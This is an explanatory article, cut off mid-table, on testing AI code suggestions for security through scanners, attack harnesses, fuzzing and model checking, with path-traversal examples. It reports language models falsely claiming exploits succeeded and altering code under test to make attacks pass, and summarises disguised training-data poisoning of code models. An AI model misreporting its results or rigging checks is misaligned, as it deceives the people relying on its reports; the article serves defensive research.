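# Testing AI code suggestions for security before they reach programmers

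## Insecure code suggestions and the proposal to test them first

A code model is a language model that writes or completes computer code. GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI introduced in June 2021, brought such models into everyday programming. It read the file a programmer was editing and offered the next line or the rest of a function. Newer products include coding agents, which edit files, run tools and deliver finished changes by themselves, often as pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before merging). Here, *suggestion* covers all of this output, from one completed line to an agent's finished change.

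Much of that code works, but some of it still contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Some researchers have proposed testing suggestions for vulnerabilities before a programmer sees them.

In 2021, the editor sent Copilot's model part of the programmer's file and the cursor position. The model, trained on a very large body of public code, continued the text piece by piece with whatever was most likely to come next. According to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), Copilot returned several candidate completions, each with a confidence score built from the probabilities of its pieces, and offered the highest-scoring one by default. The score measured how well a completion fit the code around it, so it favored safe code only to the extent that safe code was common in similar contexts.

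The security of a code suggestion depends heavily on what is already in the file. Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to complete a function that removes an email address from a database, a task that invites SQL injection (a flaw that lets an attacker's input become part of a database command). With the plain prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the researchers added another database function higher up in the file, Copilot continued in its style. None of 18 completions were vulnerable when that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were when it was unsafe. With a comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability, the count rose to 12 of 25. The samples are small and the comment's effect may be noise, but the jump from 6 of 25 to 17 of 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

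### A function that works and is insecure

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns a document whose name the user supplies. This version does the job:

```python
import os

FOLDER = "/srv/app/documents"

def read_document(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

A request for `report.txt` returns `report.txt`, so any test of ordinary use passes. But the user controls `name`, which can contain `..`, and most operating systems treat that as "one folder up". By using several of these in a row, a user can get out of the documents folder and read other files on the server, perhaps the file that holds its passwords. A user can also get out by entering a full path that starts with a slash, because Python's `os.path.join` then discards the folder and keeps only what the user typed.

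A secure version works out where the path really leads, and only then decides whether to open it:

```python
import os

FOLDER = os.path.realpath("/srv/app/documents")

def read_document(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([FOLDER, path]) != FOLDER:
        raise PermissionError("outside the documents folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
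```

The two versions behave identically for every honest user, so trying the function out gives a programmer no reason to prefer the second.

The flaw is called path traversal, and it is number 22 (CWE-22) in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw. The MITRE Corporation maintains the catalogue with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can occur in many products, from a vulnerability, an exploitable instance of that condition in one product. Path traversal is therefore a weakness, and the first `read_document` is a vulnerability when it runs on a server that strangers can reach.

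Some insecure versions include a security check that doesn't work. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue's entry on path traversal, includes a program that deletes only the first `../` from the user's input, so an input with several can still lead outside the permitted folder. Another program in the entry checks that the path begins with the permitted folder before resolving the `..` parts, so it accepts a path that begins with that folder but leads outside it. A reader skimming either program would see a security check and might well move on.

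### The early evidence

In August 2021, Pearce and colleagues became the first to systematically measure how often Copilot's code was insecure. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that a naive completion could contain one particular weakness. Most were based on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and 18 concerned hardware design. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and discarded those that would not compile, leaving 1,689 programs. Where possible, they checked these with CodeQL, a GitHub tool for static analysis (searching code for flaws without running it), and they checked the rest by hand.

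About 40% of the programs were vulnerable, as were 39% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked first. In the scenarios from the top-25 list, half of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. In all three path traversal scenarios, the first-ranked suggestion was vulnerable, as were 29 of the 48 suggestions overall. In one of the three, a Python function serving images on a website, Copilot ranked a vulnerable completion first even though 18 of the 23 were safe.

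Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose risky scenarios, so the share of everyday Copilot code that was insecure was presumably lower than 40%. Other choices lowered their count. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, though many programs had others too, and when unfinished code left room for doubt, they counted it as safe. They did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a useless but harmless completion also counted as safe. They classed code as vulnerable if it definitely showed the weakness, without trying to attack it.

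They also left out seven of the 25 weaknesses, mostly because a checker cannot find them in a single file of code. One example is cross-site request forgery, where one website sends another a request that the user never intended. To find it, a checker has to compare the page in the browser with the program on the server. Testing suggestions one at a time has the same limit.

Copilot has changed models since then, but *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of the research, cites an assessment in which newer versions still produced insecure code.

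### Ordinary mistakes and planted ones

Insecure suggestions have two different causes. One is that people publish insecure code and models learn from it. Pearce and colleagues suspected that Copilot most often reproduced the flaws that were most visible in open-source projects. Old code makes the problem worse. Programmers once considered a method called MD5 good enough for protecting stored passwords. It no longer is, but old projects that use it are still online, and Copilot frequently suggested it. The resulting flaws are unintentional, and they are mostly of familiar kinds that occur in tasks that are prone to them.

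The other cause is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way. The attacker can tie the misbehaviour to a particular setting, called a trigger context, such as a certain kind of web function. General tests can easily miss the problem because the model's work looks normal elsewhere.

Code models are exposed to data poisoning because their developers gather training code from public sources with little vetting. An obvious precaution is to run static analysis on the training data and discard any insecure code. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the University of Virginia and Microsoft, tested this precaution by training small code models on data they had poisoned themselves. They found that poisoned material can look harmless to a scanner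 and still lead the trained model to suggest insecure code. Static analysis would therefore remove crude poisoning from the training data but miss poisoning that is carefully disguised.

### The proposal

If a developer cannot trust the data, two options remain: make training robust against bad data or check the model's output. Aghakhani and colleagues ended their paper with that choice, and they put it in firmer terms when they revised the paper. In the January 2023 version, they called for training methods that are not vulnerable to poisoning or "processes that test code suggestions before they are sent to programmers". In the revised version, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024, they described an urgent need for "resilient" training methods or "rigorous testing processes".

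The idea of pairing a code model with security tools is older than this proposal. In 2021, Copilot's documentation advised programmers to use it with testing practices, security tools and their own judgment, which left the work to the programmer. Pearce and colleagues wanted security tooling during both training and generation. In that respect they asked for more than the later paper, which offers a choice between the two.

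In their discussion of defences in *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani and colleagues deliberately set aside static analysis of the code a programmer ends up with, yet a few pages later they recommend testing suggestions. They set static analysis aside because an attacker can poison a model to suggest any code, insecure or not. In their example, a cloud company might poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and it is unclear how a security scanner would flag that. The two positions are consistent if the recommendation is read narrowly. Security testing can catch a poisoned suggestion when the suggestion is insecure, but it offers little against poisoning with some other aim. For insecure code, it helps that the test doesn't depend on the cause, since a test that rejects the first `read_document` rejects it whether the model picked it up from a careless student or from an attacker.

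The recommendation takes up only half of a closing sentence. Aghakhani and colleagues don't say who should test the suggestions, what tool to use, or what standard a suggestion would have to meet.

### Who tests, and where

Who can do the testing depends on where the test stands. There are four main places for it.

- Before the model's release, its developer can set it a large number of programming tasks and count the insecure answers. This measures the model. It cannot vouch for any single suggestion that the model makes afterwards.
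- As the model produces a suggestion, a check can sit between the model and the programmer's editor. It has to finish in the time a programmer will wait, and it may have only a fragment of a program to work on.
- Before a coding agent opens a pull request, the system that runs the agent can test the finished change. By then there is often a whole project to build and run, and nobody is sitting at a cursor waiting.
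- Before merging, the people who maintain the project can test the pull request with their own tools and read it themselves.

Only the second and third of these strictly fit the proposal, which is to test suggestions before they reach a programmer. A test before merging happens later, but still before any flaw reaches people who use the software. The testers also have different knowledge. A model's developer knows the training data but may know nothing about the project that will use a suggestion, and the reverse is true of the project's maintainers.

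### With what, and how well

Static analysis can examine code that is incomplete or that would be dangerous to run. In the first `read_document`, a scanner can follow `name` from the user to the `open` call and report that nothing restricts it. Dynamic testing means running the code on chosen inputs, including attacks, and watching what it does. For `read_document`, the tester calls the function with a name that leads out of the folder and checks whether it returns a file. MITRE rates both approaches as highly effective against path traversal. Other weaknesses are harder to detect. Pearce and colleagues found that CodeQL had only a limited ability to work out the size of a memory buffer, and noted that some weaknesses call for fuzzing, a form of dynamic testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs.

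Testing code requires an oracle, which is the test or judge that decides whether the code counts as working or as secure. An oracle for function might request `report.txt` and compare the contents, and both versions of `read_document` would pass. An oracle for security has to request something forbidden and check that the request is refused. It can be too weak. The program that deletes only the first `../` passes if the oracle tries one step upwards but fails if it tries two, so a pass shows only that the code withstood the attacks included in the test.

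Recall and precision measure how good a check is. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. A check with low recall misses vulnerabilities, and one with low precision gives programmers many false alarms. A check can reach perfect recall by flagging every program, so neither measure is enough on its own.

Precision has a further catch, because it depends on how much insecure code there is to find. Imagine a check that flags 80% of insecure programs and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones, and run it on two batches of 1,000 programs:

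| Insecure programs in the batch | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 80% | 84% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 80% | 30% |

The first batch has about the same share of insecure code as Pearce and colleagues found in their risky scenarios. The second might be closer to routine work. The check is the same in both, but in the second batch seven of every ten alarms are false, and a programmer who gets that many false alarms may soon stop reading the alarms.

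## Scanning code without running it

Researchers who measure the security of AI-written code usually do so with static analysis. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025, and eight used static analysis tools to judge the code. The quality of these tools affects both how well a scanner can check a model's code before it reaches a programmer and the published figures on how much AI-written code is insecure.

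### Turning text into a tree

The crudest scanner is a text search. Someone worried about SQL injection could search a web program for the word "request" to find every place where it reads a user's request. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, a 2023 introduction to static analysis by the security researcher Sylwia Budzynska, explains that this search also finds comments and harmless functions that contain the word. The genuine hits are not much more useful, since a program may read users' input in dozens of places and do nothing dangerous with most of it.

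Early security scanners such as Flawfinder and RATS removed the comments from code and split the rest into tokens, which are the names, numbers, brackets and other small units of a programming language. They then compared the names with a list of risky functions. They reported every use of these functions, including many that were safe.

Modern scanners then parse the tokens, as a compiler does, into an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program fit together. For `open(path)`, the tree has a node for the function call, with branches for the function's name and its argument. This lets rules describe the structure of code. A rule for SQL injection, for example, might pick out calls to the database's `execute` function but skip those whose argument is fixed text, since that contains nothing from the user. Some flaws can be found this way alone. For instance, a single setting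 in a function call often shows that a web program runs in debug mode, which can give strangers a console for running their own code.

### Following the data

Path traversal is harder, because there is nothing wrong with opening a file. The danger lies in the connection between the file's name and the user. Suppose a website built with Flask, a Python web framework, uses the insecure `read_document`:

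```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args.get("name")
    return read_document(name)
```

Security researchers call the place where untrusted data enters a program a *source*, and a function that can do harm with that data a *sink*. Here the source is `request.args.get`, which takes the name from the web request, and the sink is the `open` call inside `read_document`. A scanner connects them by taint tracking:

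1. It marks whatever comes out of the source as tainted.
2. It passes the mark on to anything the program makes from tainted data. `name` is tainted, so the `path` that `os.path.join` builds from it is tainted too.
3. It drops the mark if the data goes through a sanitizer, which is a step that the rule's author has listed as making the data safe.
4. If tainted data reaches the sink, it raises an alarm.

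The scanner uses a control flow graph, which maps the orders in which the program's statements can run, to determine which routes are possible. Ordinary data flow analysis uses the same graph but follows a value only while it stays unchanged, so it would stop tracking the value at `os.path.join`.

A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on its list of sanitizers. GitHub notes that a scanner may not recognise a project's own unusual safety check and will then raise a false alarm. The secure `read_document` would trigger a false alarm under any rule that didn't recognise its `commonpath` check as a sanitizer.

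A scanner can also make the opposite and worse mistake of missing a real vulnerability. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, which documents CodeQL's path traversal rule, includes a function meant as a secure example. The function resolves the path and checks that the result starts with `/server/static/images`. This blocks access to the server's password file, but it would let users read files in a neighbouring folder named `/server/static/images-private`, because that path starts with the same characters. The documentation nevertheless describes the resulting path as safe regardless of what the user enters. A scanner that accepts such a check as a sanitizer will not report the vulnerability.

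Tracing data through a large program is slow and uncertain. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the source code of library functions may be unavailable, and some of a program's behaviour can't be known until it runs. CodeQL therefore has a fast local analysis that covers one function and a slower global analysis that covers the whole program.

### Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on the same flaw

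Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are scanners that researchers often run on AI-written Python, and they differ in how many of these steps they take.

Bandit analyses only the syntax tree. According to PyCQA, the group that maintains it, Bandit builds a tree for each file and runs small tests on the tree's nodes. Bandit's *Test Plugins* lists tests for hard-coded passwords, weak cryptography, debug mode and several dozen other problems. None of them covers opening a file at a path the user chose (the closest concerns unpacking archives), so Bandit would not warn of path traversal in the download code.

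Semgrep's rules look like the code they match, with gaps for the parts that vary. A simple rule could match every `open` call whose path isn't fixed text, but it would flag the secure `read_document` along with the insecure one. A taint rule is more precise. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* explains that only the paid version tracks taint from one function to another. In the download code, the source and the sink are in different functions, so the free version would miss the flaw, though it could find it if all the code were in one function. Semgrep warns that the free version "will miss many true positives" in security work because of this limit.

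CodeQL turns a program into a database that contains its syntax tree, control flow graph and data flow graph, and each rule is a query on that database. CodeQL's path traversal query is meant to find this flaw. One of the insecure examples in its documentation joins a folder to a name from a web request, as `read_document` does. Global analysis can follow the name from `download` into `read_document`.

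The query also works on real AI output. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked seven AI tools for a function that sends the browser the image named in the web address. Google's Gemini put the name straight into the file path, and CodeQL flagged the code. IBM's watsonx used a Flask function that blocks access to files outside the given folder, and CodeQL raised no path traversal alarm.

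This assumes that the scanner has the code for `download`. A code model might suggest only `read_document`, which doesn't show that `name` comes from a stranger. A taint rule that starts from web requests would then find no source. Treating every function's inputs as untrusted would give the rule a source, but the scanner would then also flag functions that only trusted code calls.

### Scanners against human reviewers

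Measuring how often scanners are right requires checking the same code by other means. Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for an earlier study, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was designed to invite one weakness from MITRE's top 25. GPT-4o had criticised its own code and then improved it, a procedure that the earlier study had found to give the most secure results.

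One trained reviewer read all 1,080 programs and marked whether each had the targeted weakness. Another independently read one program per task, and a faculty expert settled the disagreements they could not resolve through discussion. The two reviewers agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

Firouzi and Ghafari then compared the results from CodeQL and Semgrep with these labels. Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but it often disagreed with the reviewers about which programs were secure. CodeQL rated 80% secure.

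| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Both tools flag the program | 0.30 | 0.76 |

So CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of Semgrep's alarms were false. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages, using totals of 421 vulnerable programs and 659 secure ones. The last row combines the other three.

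| A program is rejected if | Vulnerable programs caught | False alarms | Programs passed | Share of passed programs still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 143 | 71 | 866 | 32% |
| Semgrep flags it | 227 | 210 | 643 | 30% |
| both flag it | 126 | 40 | 914 | 32% |
| either flags it | 244 | 240 | 596 | 30% |

Before scanning, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. If a team had rejected every program that CodeQL flagged, about 32% of the remaining programs would still have been vulnerable, so passing the scan was only weak evidence that a program was secure.

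Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only about 17 more vulnerable programs and raises about 30 more false alarms. Semgrep had already caught about 126 of the 143 vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught. Together the two tools catch about 58% of the vulnerable programs, compared with the 70% or so they would catch if they missed programs independently of each other (1 − 0.66 × 0.46). Both tools probably have rules for the same well-known mistakes and miss the same unusual ones.

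By the same arithmetic, CodeQL wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure programs. In routine work, the share of programs that are insecure may be closer to 5%. At that share, if its error rates stayed the same, CodeQL would raise about 17 correct alarms and 102 false ones per 1,000 programs, a precision of 14%. Semgrep's precision would be about 8%.

These numbers come from one model, one programming language and two scanners. The self-criticism may have removed the easy flaws before the scanners ran, which would make the scanners look worse than they would on raw output. Because the reviewers looked only for the targeted weakness, a program they marked secure could have another flaw, so a few of the "false" alarms might be justified. Firouzi and Ghafari state that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the labels, but the scanners' recall and precision imply about 68% for CodeQL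 and 63% for Semgrep. Since this reverses the order, the agreement figures are best disregarded.

One of the programs that both scanners missed was supposed to redirect users only to pages on a permitted website. It checked the address with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, but a carefully built address could match the pattern and still lead to another site. GPT-4o repeatedly offered this program as secure. CodeQL has a rule for careless address checks, but it looks for a few particular comparisons, such as testing whether an address starts with certain text. The program made a similar mistake in a different form, which may be why the rule didn't catch it.

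### Gaps in the rules

An earlier comparison found an even lower figure for CodeQL. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, had Copilot complete 130 unfinished Python programs covering 75 types of weakness. They checked the results by hand and found the targeted weakness in 96 programs (73.84%). CodeQL reported it in 24 (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%). Even if all of these reports were correct, recall was only 25% for CodeQL and about 15% for Bandit.

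The test's design partly explains the result. Siddiq and Santos tested for many kinds of weakness, including rare ones, and counted an alarm only if it carried the CWE number they were looking for. But they took 36 of the 130 examples from CodeQL's own documentation, which should have favoured CodeQL.

Recall probably depends heavily on how well a scanner's rules match the code in the test. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite a much higher recall, 79%, for the detector that comes with CyberSecEval, another set of security tests for code models.

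Some weaknesses have no scanning rule. Morkonda and colleagues gave seven AI tools 81 Python tasks aimed at 12 weaknesses from MITRE's top 25. CodeQL found no instances of six of the weaknesses, and it had no query for three of those six. The three appear to be missing authentication, unrestricted file uploads and poorly protected passwords, since the researchers had to take severity ratings for these from outside CodeQL.

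They then had GPT-4o search for the six weaknesses that CodeQL had failed to find, and it reported 436 instances. Nobody measured how accurate those reports were, so the number is rough, but it is large compared with the 559 vulnerabilities that CodeQL reported for the other six. CodeQL missed SQL injection even though taint tracking is a standard way to detect it and CodeQL has a query for it. Perhaps many of the snippets were too short to show where their data came from.

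Scanners also give different results for the same code. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 tasks. CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness in the programs, Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, reported 10, and CodeShield, Meta's scanner for AI-written code, reported 3. When the researchers told the models to write secure code, CodeQL's count fell to 29 but Snyk Code's rose to 12.

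Part of the difference comes from the number of rules each tool has. Snyk Code had 31 for these languages, and CodeShield had 23. Labelling also inflates CodeQL's figure, because one alarm can carry several CWE numbers. CodeQL's Python rule for path traversal, for example, carries five. In the results of Shahid and colleagues, four path-related weaknesses have identical counts for every model, which suggests that a single rule produced all four.

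In their study, CodeQL also could not build its database for the models' C and C++ files that failed to compile. Half-finished suggestions often won't compile either, so how well static analysis handles fragments depends on the tool and the language.

### Flaws that leave no pattern

More rules would close some of these gaps, but not all of them. For example, the secure `read_document` keeps every user inside the documents folder. That is enough if the folder holds product brochures, but if it holds customers' invoices, any customer who guesses the name of another customer's invoice can read it. Whether the same code has a flaw depends on who is supposed to read the files, and that may not be written down anywhere in the program.

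A missing permission check is hard to detect by scanning code. Taint tracking looks for dangerous data flows, but here the data flow is ordinary and the program only lacks a check. A rule that flagged every function without a permission check would also flag all the functions that are meant to be public.

Faulty business logic is even harder for a scanner to detect. Suppose an online shop lets a customer order minus two shirts and subtracts their price from the bill, or accepts the same discount code repeatedly. Every line does ordinary arithmetic on ordinary data, so recognizing the error requires knowing how shops work, and probably how this shop works. GitHub acknowledges that some vulnerabilities can be found only through manual analysis.

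A project can partly solve this problem by writing scanner rules for its own conventions. If every private page must first call a certain login function, a rule can report any page that doesn't call it and isn't on a list of public pages. Semgrep advertises this use and gives the example of a rule that checks whether a program verifies transactions before making them. Such a rule catches a missing check but can miss an inadequate one, so a page that confirms the customer has logged in and then shows someone else's invoice would pass.

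### What scanning is good for

Scanning is very effective at finding flaws that leave a pattern. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL reported 381 cases in which code exposed sensitive information, and 69% of them were Flask programs with debug mode switched on. A person reading hundreds of programs might well overlook this small setting, but a scanner with the right rule can find it every time, and turning it off takes seconds.

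Scanning also takes little preparation, because nobody has to set up a database or web server or think of an attack. Semgrep runs on the programmer's own machine and by default doesn't upload the code. It can report only the problems that a pull request introduces, so the programmer doesn't have to sort through older ones.

A scanner's alarm gives the location of the suspected flaw. Semgrep's taint rules also show a route from source to sink, so a programmer can check the claim step by step, and a coding agent could use the same information to attempt a repair. The same version of a scanner with the same rules should give the same answer on the same code, which makes it possible to tell whether a change to a model or a prompt has made a difference. Siddiq and Santos suggested that even a scanner with poor recall could be useful for quick comparisons between models. In their small test, CodeQL,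 Bandit and manual review all found more vulnerable programs from Copilot than from InCoder, an open-source model, though the differences were slight.

When CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged a program, the alarm was correct in about three-quarters of cases, so a team could block those programs and only attach a warning to those flagged by one tool. Some vendors now use AI models to sort the alarms before a person reads them.

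Scanners improve with new rules and deeper analysis. Once someone has written a rule for a newly discovered mistake, the scanner can apply it to every later suggestion with almost no extra work. Semgrep advertises that its paid version, which follows data across functions and files, finds 250% more real problems than the free one. This is the vendor's own figure, but it fits the download example, where the free version fails to follow data between two short functions. Even with these improvements, a scanner only predicts what code will do, and researchers have carried out working attacks on programs that scanners had passed.

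## Running code against attacks

Dynamic testing runs the suggested code against attacks, whereas a scanner predicts whether the code is vulnerable. Dynamic testing takes more preparation because a suggestion is seldom a complete program, and code of unknown quality should not run on an important machine.

### From fragment to verdict

Testing one suggestion takes five steps.

1. The tester builds an isolated environment, usually a container, which is a closed-off space on a computer with its own files. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, gave their containers no network access, 256 MB of memory and a time limit, so harmful code could do little damage.
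2. The tester supplies whatever the suggestion needs but doesn't include, such as libraries, files, a database or a logged-in user. The code that sets this up and calls the suggestion is known as a harness.
3. Functional tests check that the code does its job. Without them, a function that refused every request would look perfectly secure.
4. The harness sends attack inputs.
5. An oracle decides, from what the code did, whether an attack succeeded.

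For the download code, the harness creates the documents folder with `report.txt` in it and puts a file containing a random string just outside the folder. A request for `report.txt` should return the report. The harness then tries to reach files outside the folder, using names that go up one level, go up several levels, or give a full path. If the random string appears in any reply, the code is vulnerable. The first `read_document` returns the string, and the second raises an error.

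These two versions are also a good way to check the test itself, which should fail one and pass the other. The benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used includes both versions for every task.

The same method can find a missing permission check, which a scanner can't detect by matching patterns in the code. The test harness creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoice. To write this test, someone has to know that the shop forbids customers from viewing each other's invoices.

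### Evidence that an attacker can't fake

The random string matters because AI agents now write many of these attacks, and an agent may falsely report success. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) had language models write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects and told the models to print a success marker only after checking that the attack had worked. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit finished cleanly and printed the marker, but only 65 of those 116 exploits had reached the vulnerable code.

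*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) has an independent oracle, rather than the attacking agent, judge whether an attack succeeded. The agent and the target website run on separate machines. The oracle plants a secret file on the target, and the agent has to submit the file's contents. The oracle replies only whether they match. Other attacks leave other traces, such as a changed database row or a connection from the target to a listening program that the agent can't contact.

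One exploit script in their paper shows why this is needed. Its built-in success check returns "true" for any server reply except one particular error message, so an agent that trusted this check could mistake an unrelated error page for a working attack.

A model can also make an exploit work by changing the program under test, in which case the result may not hold for the original program. *SmartPoC* (2025), which tests smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), warns that a model may redefine a key function or bypass the intended route through the code. A harness should therefore keep the suggested code where the attacking agent can't edit it.

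### Fuzzing

Fuzzing generates test inputs automatically, so testing isn't limited to the attacks a tester thinks to write by hand. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on each result. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches a new part and build further inputs from it, which takes them deeper into the program.

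The usual oracle is a crash. For C and C++, testers often add a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't access. Neither would catch the vulnerability in the first `read_document`, which can return the server's password file without crashing. The function does raise an error whenever a file doesn't exist, so a careless fuzzing setup would report many harmless errors and miss the vulnerability. A better harness would record which file the function opens and flag any outside the folder.

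*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well fuzzing finds bugs in AI-written code. A code model wrote 1,152 solutions to 96 programming puzzles, and half of the prompts were designed to steer it towards mistakes. A language model also wrote the harnesses. It read the limits on each puzzle's inputs, favoured extreme values, and added checks for crashes, timeouts, numbers too large for their variables, and answers that changed between identical runs.

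They tried several methods on half of the solutions, 336 with bugs and 240 without, according to the puzzles' official tests.

| Method | Buggy programs found | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated unit tests | 163 | 49% | 69 |
| Fuzzing, equal time for each program | 245 | 73% | 337 |
| Fuzzing, more time for riskier programs | 226 | 67% | 141 |
| Unit tests, then risk-based fuzzing | 267 | 79% | 148 |

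The combination did best because unit tests can catch a wrong answer that causes no crash or delay. Extra fuzzing time helped less and less. The equal-time method's published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 43 of the 240 sound programs. Many of these bugs were slow algorithms or wrong answers, which aren't necessarily vulnerabilities, so the figures are weak evidence about web code like the download function.

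Setting up a fuzzer for a large library takes skill, but AI models can now do much of the work. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an experiment on zlib, a widely used compression library. The security firm told the model which class of bug to look for but not how to find it. The model predicted that reading such thoroughly reviewed code would reveal little, and it built a fuzzing setup that produced several findings.

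### Attacking code that scanners had passed

Pourleyli and colleagues tested how much insecure code scanners miss by attacking the code that passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three sets of security-related code. The scanners flagged 701 samples and passed 654.

An AI agent then read each of the 654 files five times and proposed possible flaws, consulting MITRE's catalogue before naming one. Pourleyli and colleagues kept a candidate flaw only if it came up in at least three readings, which left 394 candidates in 235 files. A second agent wrote a harness for each candidate, attacked the code in a container and gave a verdict. It did this five times per candidate, and at least three of the five verdicts had to confirm the flaw. For path traversal, the agent had to show access to a file outside the intended folder.

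The agent confirmed 120 candidates and partly confirmed another 20, where the behaviour fitted the flaw but the evidence did not show a full exploit. It failed to trigger 208 and could not reliably test 46. The confirmed and partly confirmed flaws were in 95 files, or 14.53% of those that both scanners had passed. The fully confirmed flaws were in 83 files (12.69%).

The results differed greatly between the three datasets:

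| Dataset | Samples | Candidate flaws | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode (risky scenarios for coding agents) | 810 | 315 | 106 | 33.7% |
| CyberNative (vulnerable code written by language models) | 424 | 42 | 12 | 28.6% |
| SecurityEval (security-related programming tasks) | 121 | 37 | 2 | 5.4% |

RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed flaws, so the headline rate mostly describes RedCode. All three collections concentrate on risky code. CyberNative shows that AI-written code can pass both scanners and still be open to attack, but its samples are vulnerable by design. The study doesn't show how often this happens in everyday suggestions, though the confirmation of just two of SecurityEval's 37 candidates suggests that it may be much rarer in them.

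The largest group of confirmed flaws (27) let an attacker exhaust the computer's memory or processing time. Such flaws may appear only when the code runs. Path traversal accounted for seven confirmations out of 35 candidates, even though Bandit had reported that weakness in other samples.

Five of the confirmed flaw types never appeared in either scanner's reports on any of the 1,355 samples:

- random number generators too predictable for security use (15 confirmed)
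- password hashing that is too fast, which makes guessing cheap (9)
- file names or paths under a user's control (6)
- no limit on the resources a user can claim (6)
- missing permission checks (6)

Labelling may explain part of this list. The first type is a narrower form of CWE-330, insufficient randomness, which Bandit reported elsewhere. But the confirmed cases were all in files where both scanners had found nothing, so if the confirmations were right, both scanners did miss them.

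The same small model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, both proposed the flaws and tested for them, and no human expert checked the verdicts. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. Some confirmations also deserve less trust than others. All 29 candidates in the two randomness categories were confirmed, but Pourleyli and colleagues note that this often meant only showing that the generator was not a cryptographic one. That is much weaker evidence than retrieving a planted secret from a file, because it does not show that an attacker could predict a password reset code.

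The count could also be too low. The second agent attacked only what the first had proposed, so it did not attack 419 of the 654 files.

The scanners checked all the samples in 77 seconds. The two agents took 28.7 hours and used 96.3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testing one candidate five times took under three minutes on average, though the slowest single attempt took more than 20. Few programmers would wait that long for a line to be completed, but a coding agent could wait that long before opening a pull request.

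### Proving that a flaw is absent

Even a hundred million fuzzing runs cover a tiny share of a program's possible inputs. Formal verification covers all of them by reasoning about the program mathematically. The tester states a property, such as "the program never writes past the end of an array", and a tool searches for a proof or for an input that violates the property.

One common method, bounded model checking, looks at every possible run of the program up to a limit of *k* steps. It turns the question "can anything go wrong within *k* steps?" into a single formula:

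```text
start(s0) AND step(s0, s1) AND ... AND step(sk-1, sk)
          AND (bad(s0) OR bad(s1) OR ... OR bad(sk))
```

Each *s* is a state of the program, meaning the values of its variables and its position in the code. The first line describes a legitimate run, and the second requires the property to fail somewhere along it. A tool called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. If it shows that none exist, the property holds for every input, but only up to *k* steps.

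Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, applied this method on a very large scale. Their opening example is a short C program that GPT-4 wrote to add two numbers. On a typical computer, its integer variables can hold values only up to 2,147,483,647. If a user enters that number and 1, the program outputs −2,147,483,648. The solver finds these inputs, which a tester might never try.

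They collected 331,000 C programs from nine models and checked them with a tool named ESBMC. In an earlier study, they had followed each loop only once, so a program whose flaw appeared on the second pass counted as safe. This time they let ESBMC keep extending the limit until it found a flaw, proved that none of the flaws it looks for could occur at any depth, or reached 500 seconds. After removing near-duplicates, Tihanyi and colleagues had results for 310,531 programs:

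| Result | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| ESBMC found a counterexample | 62.07% |
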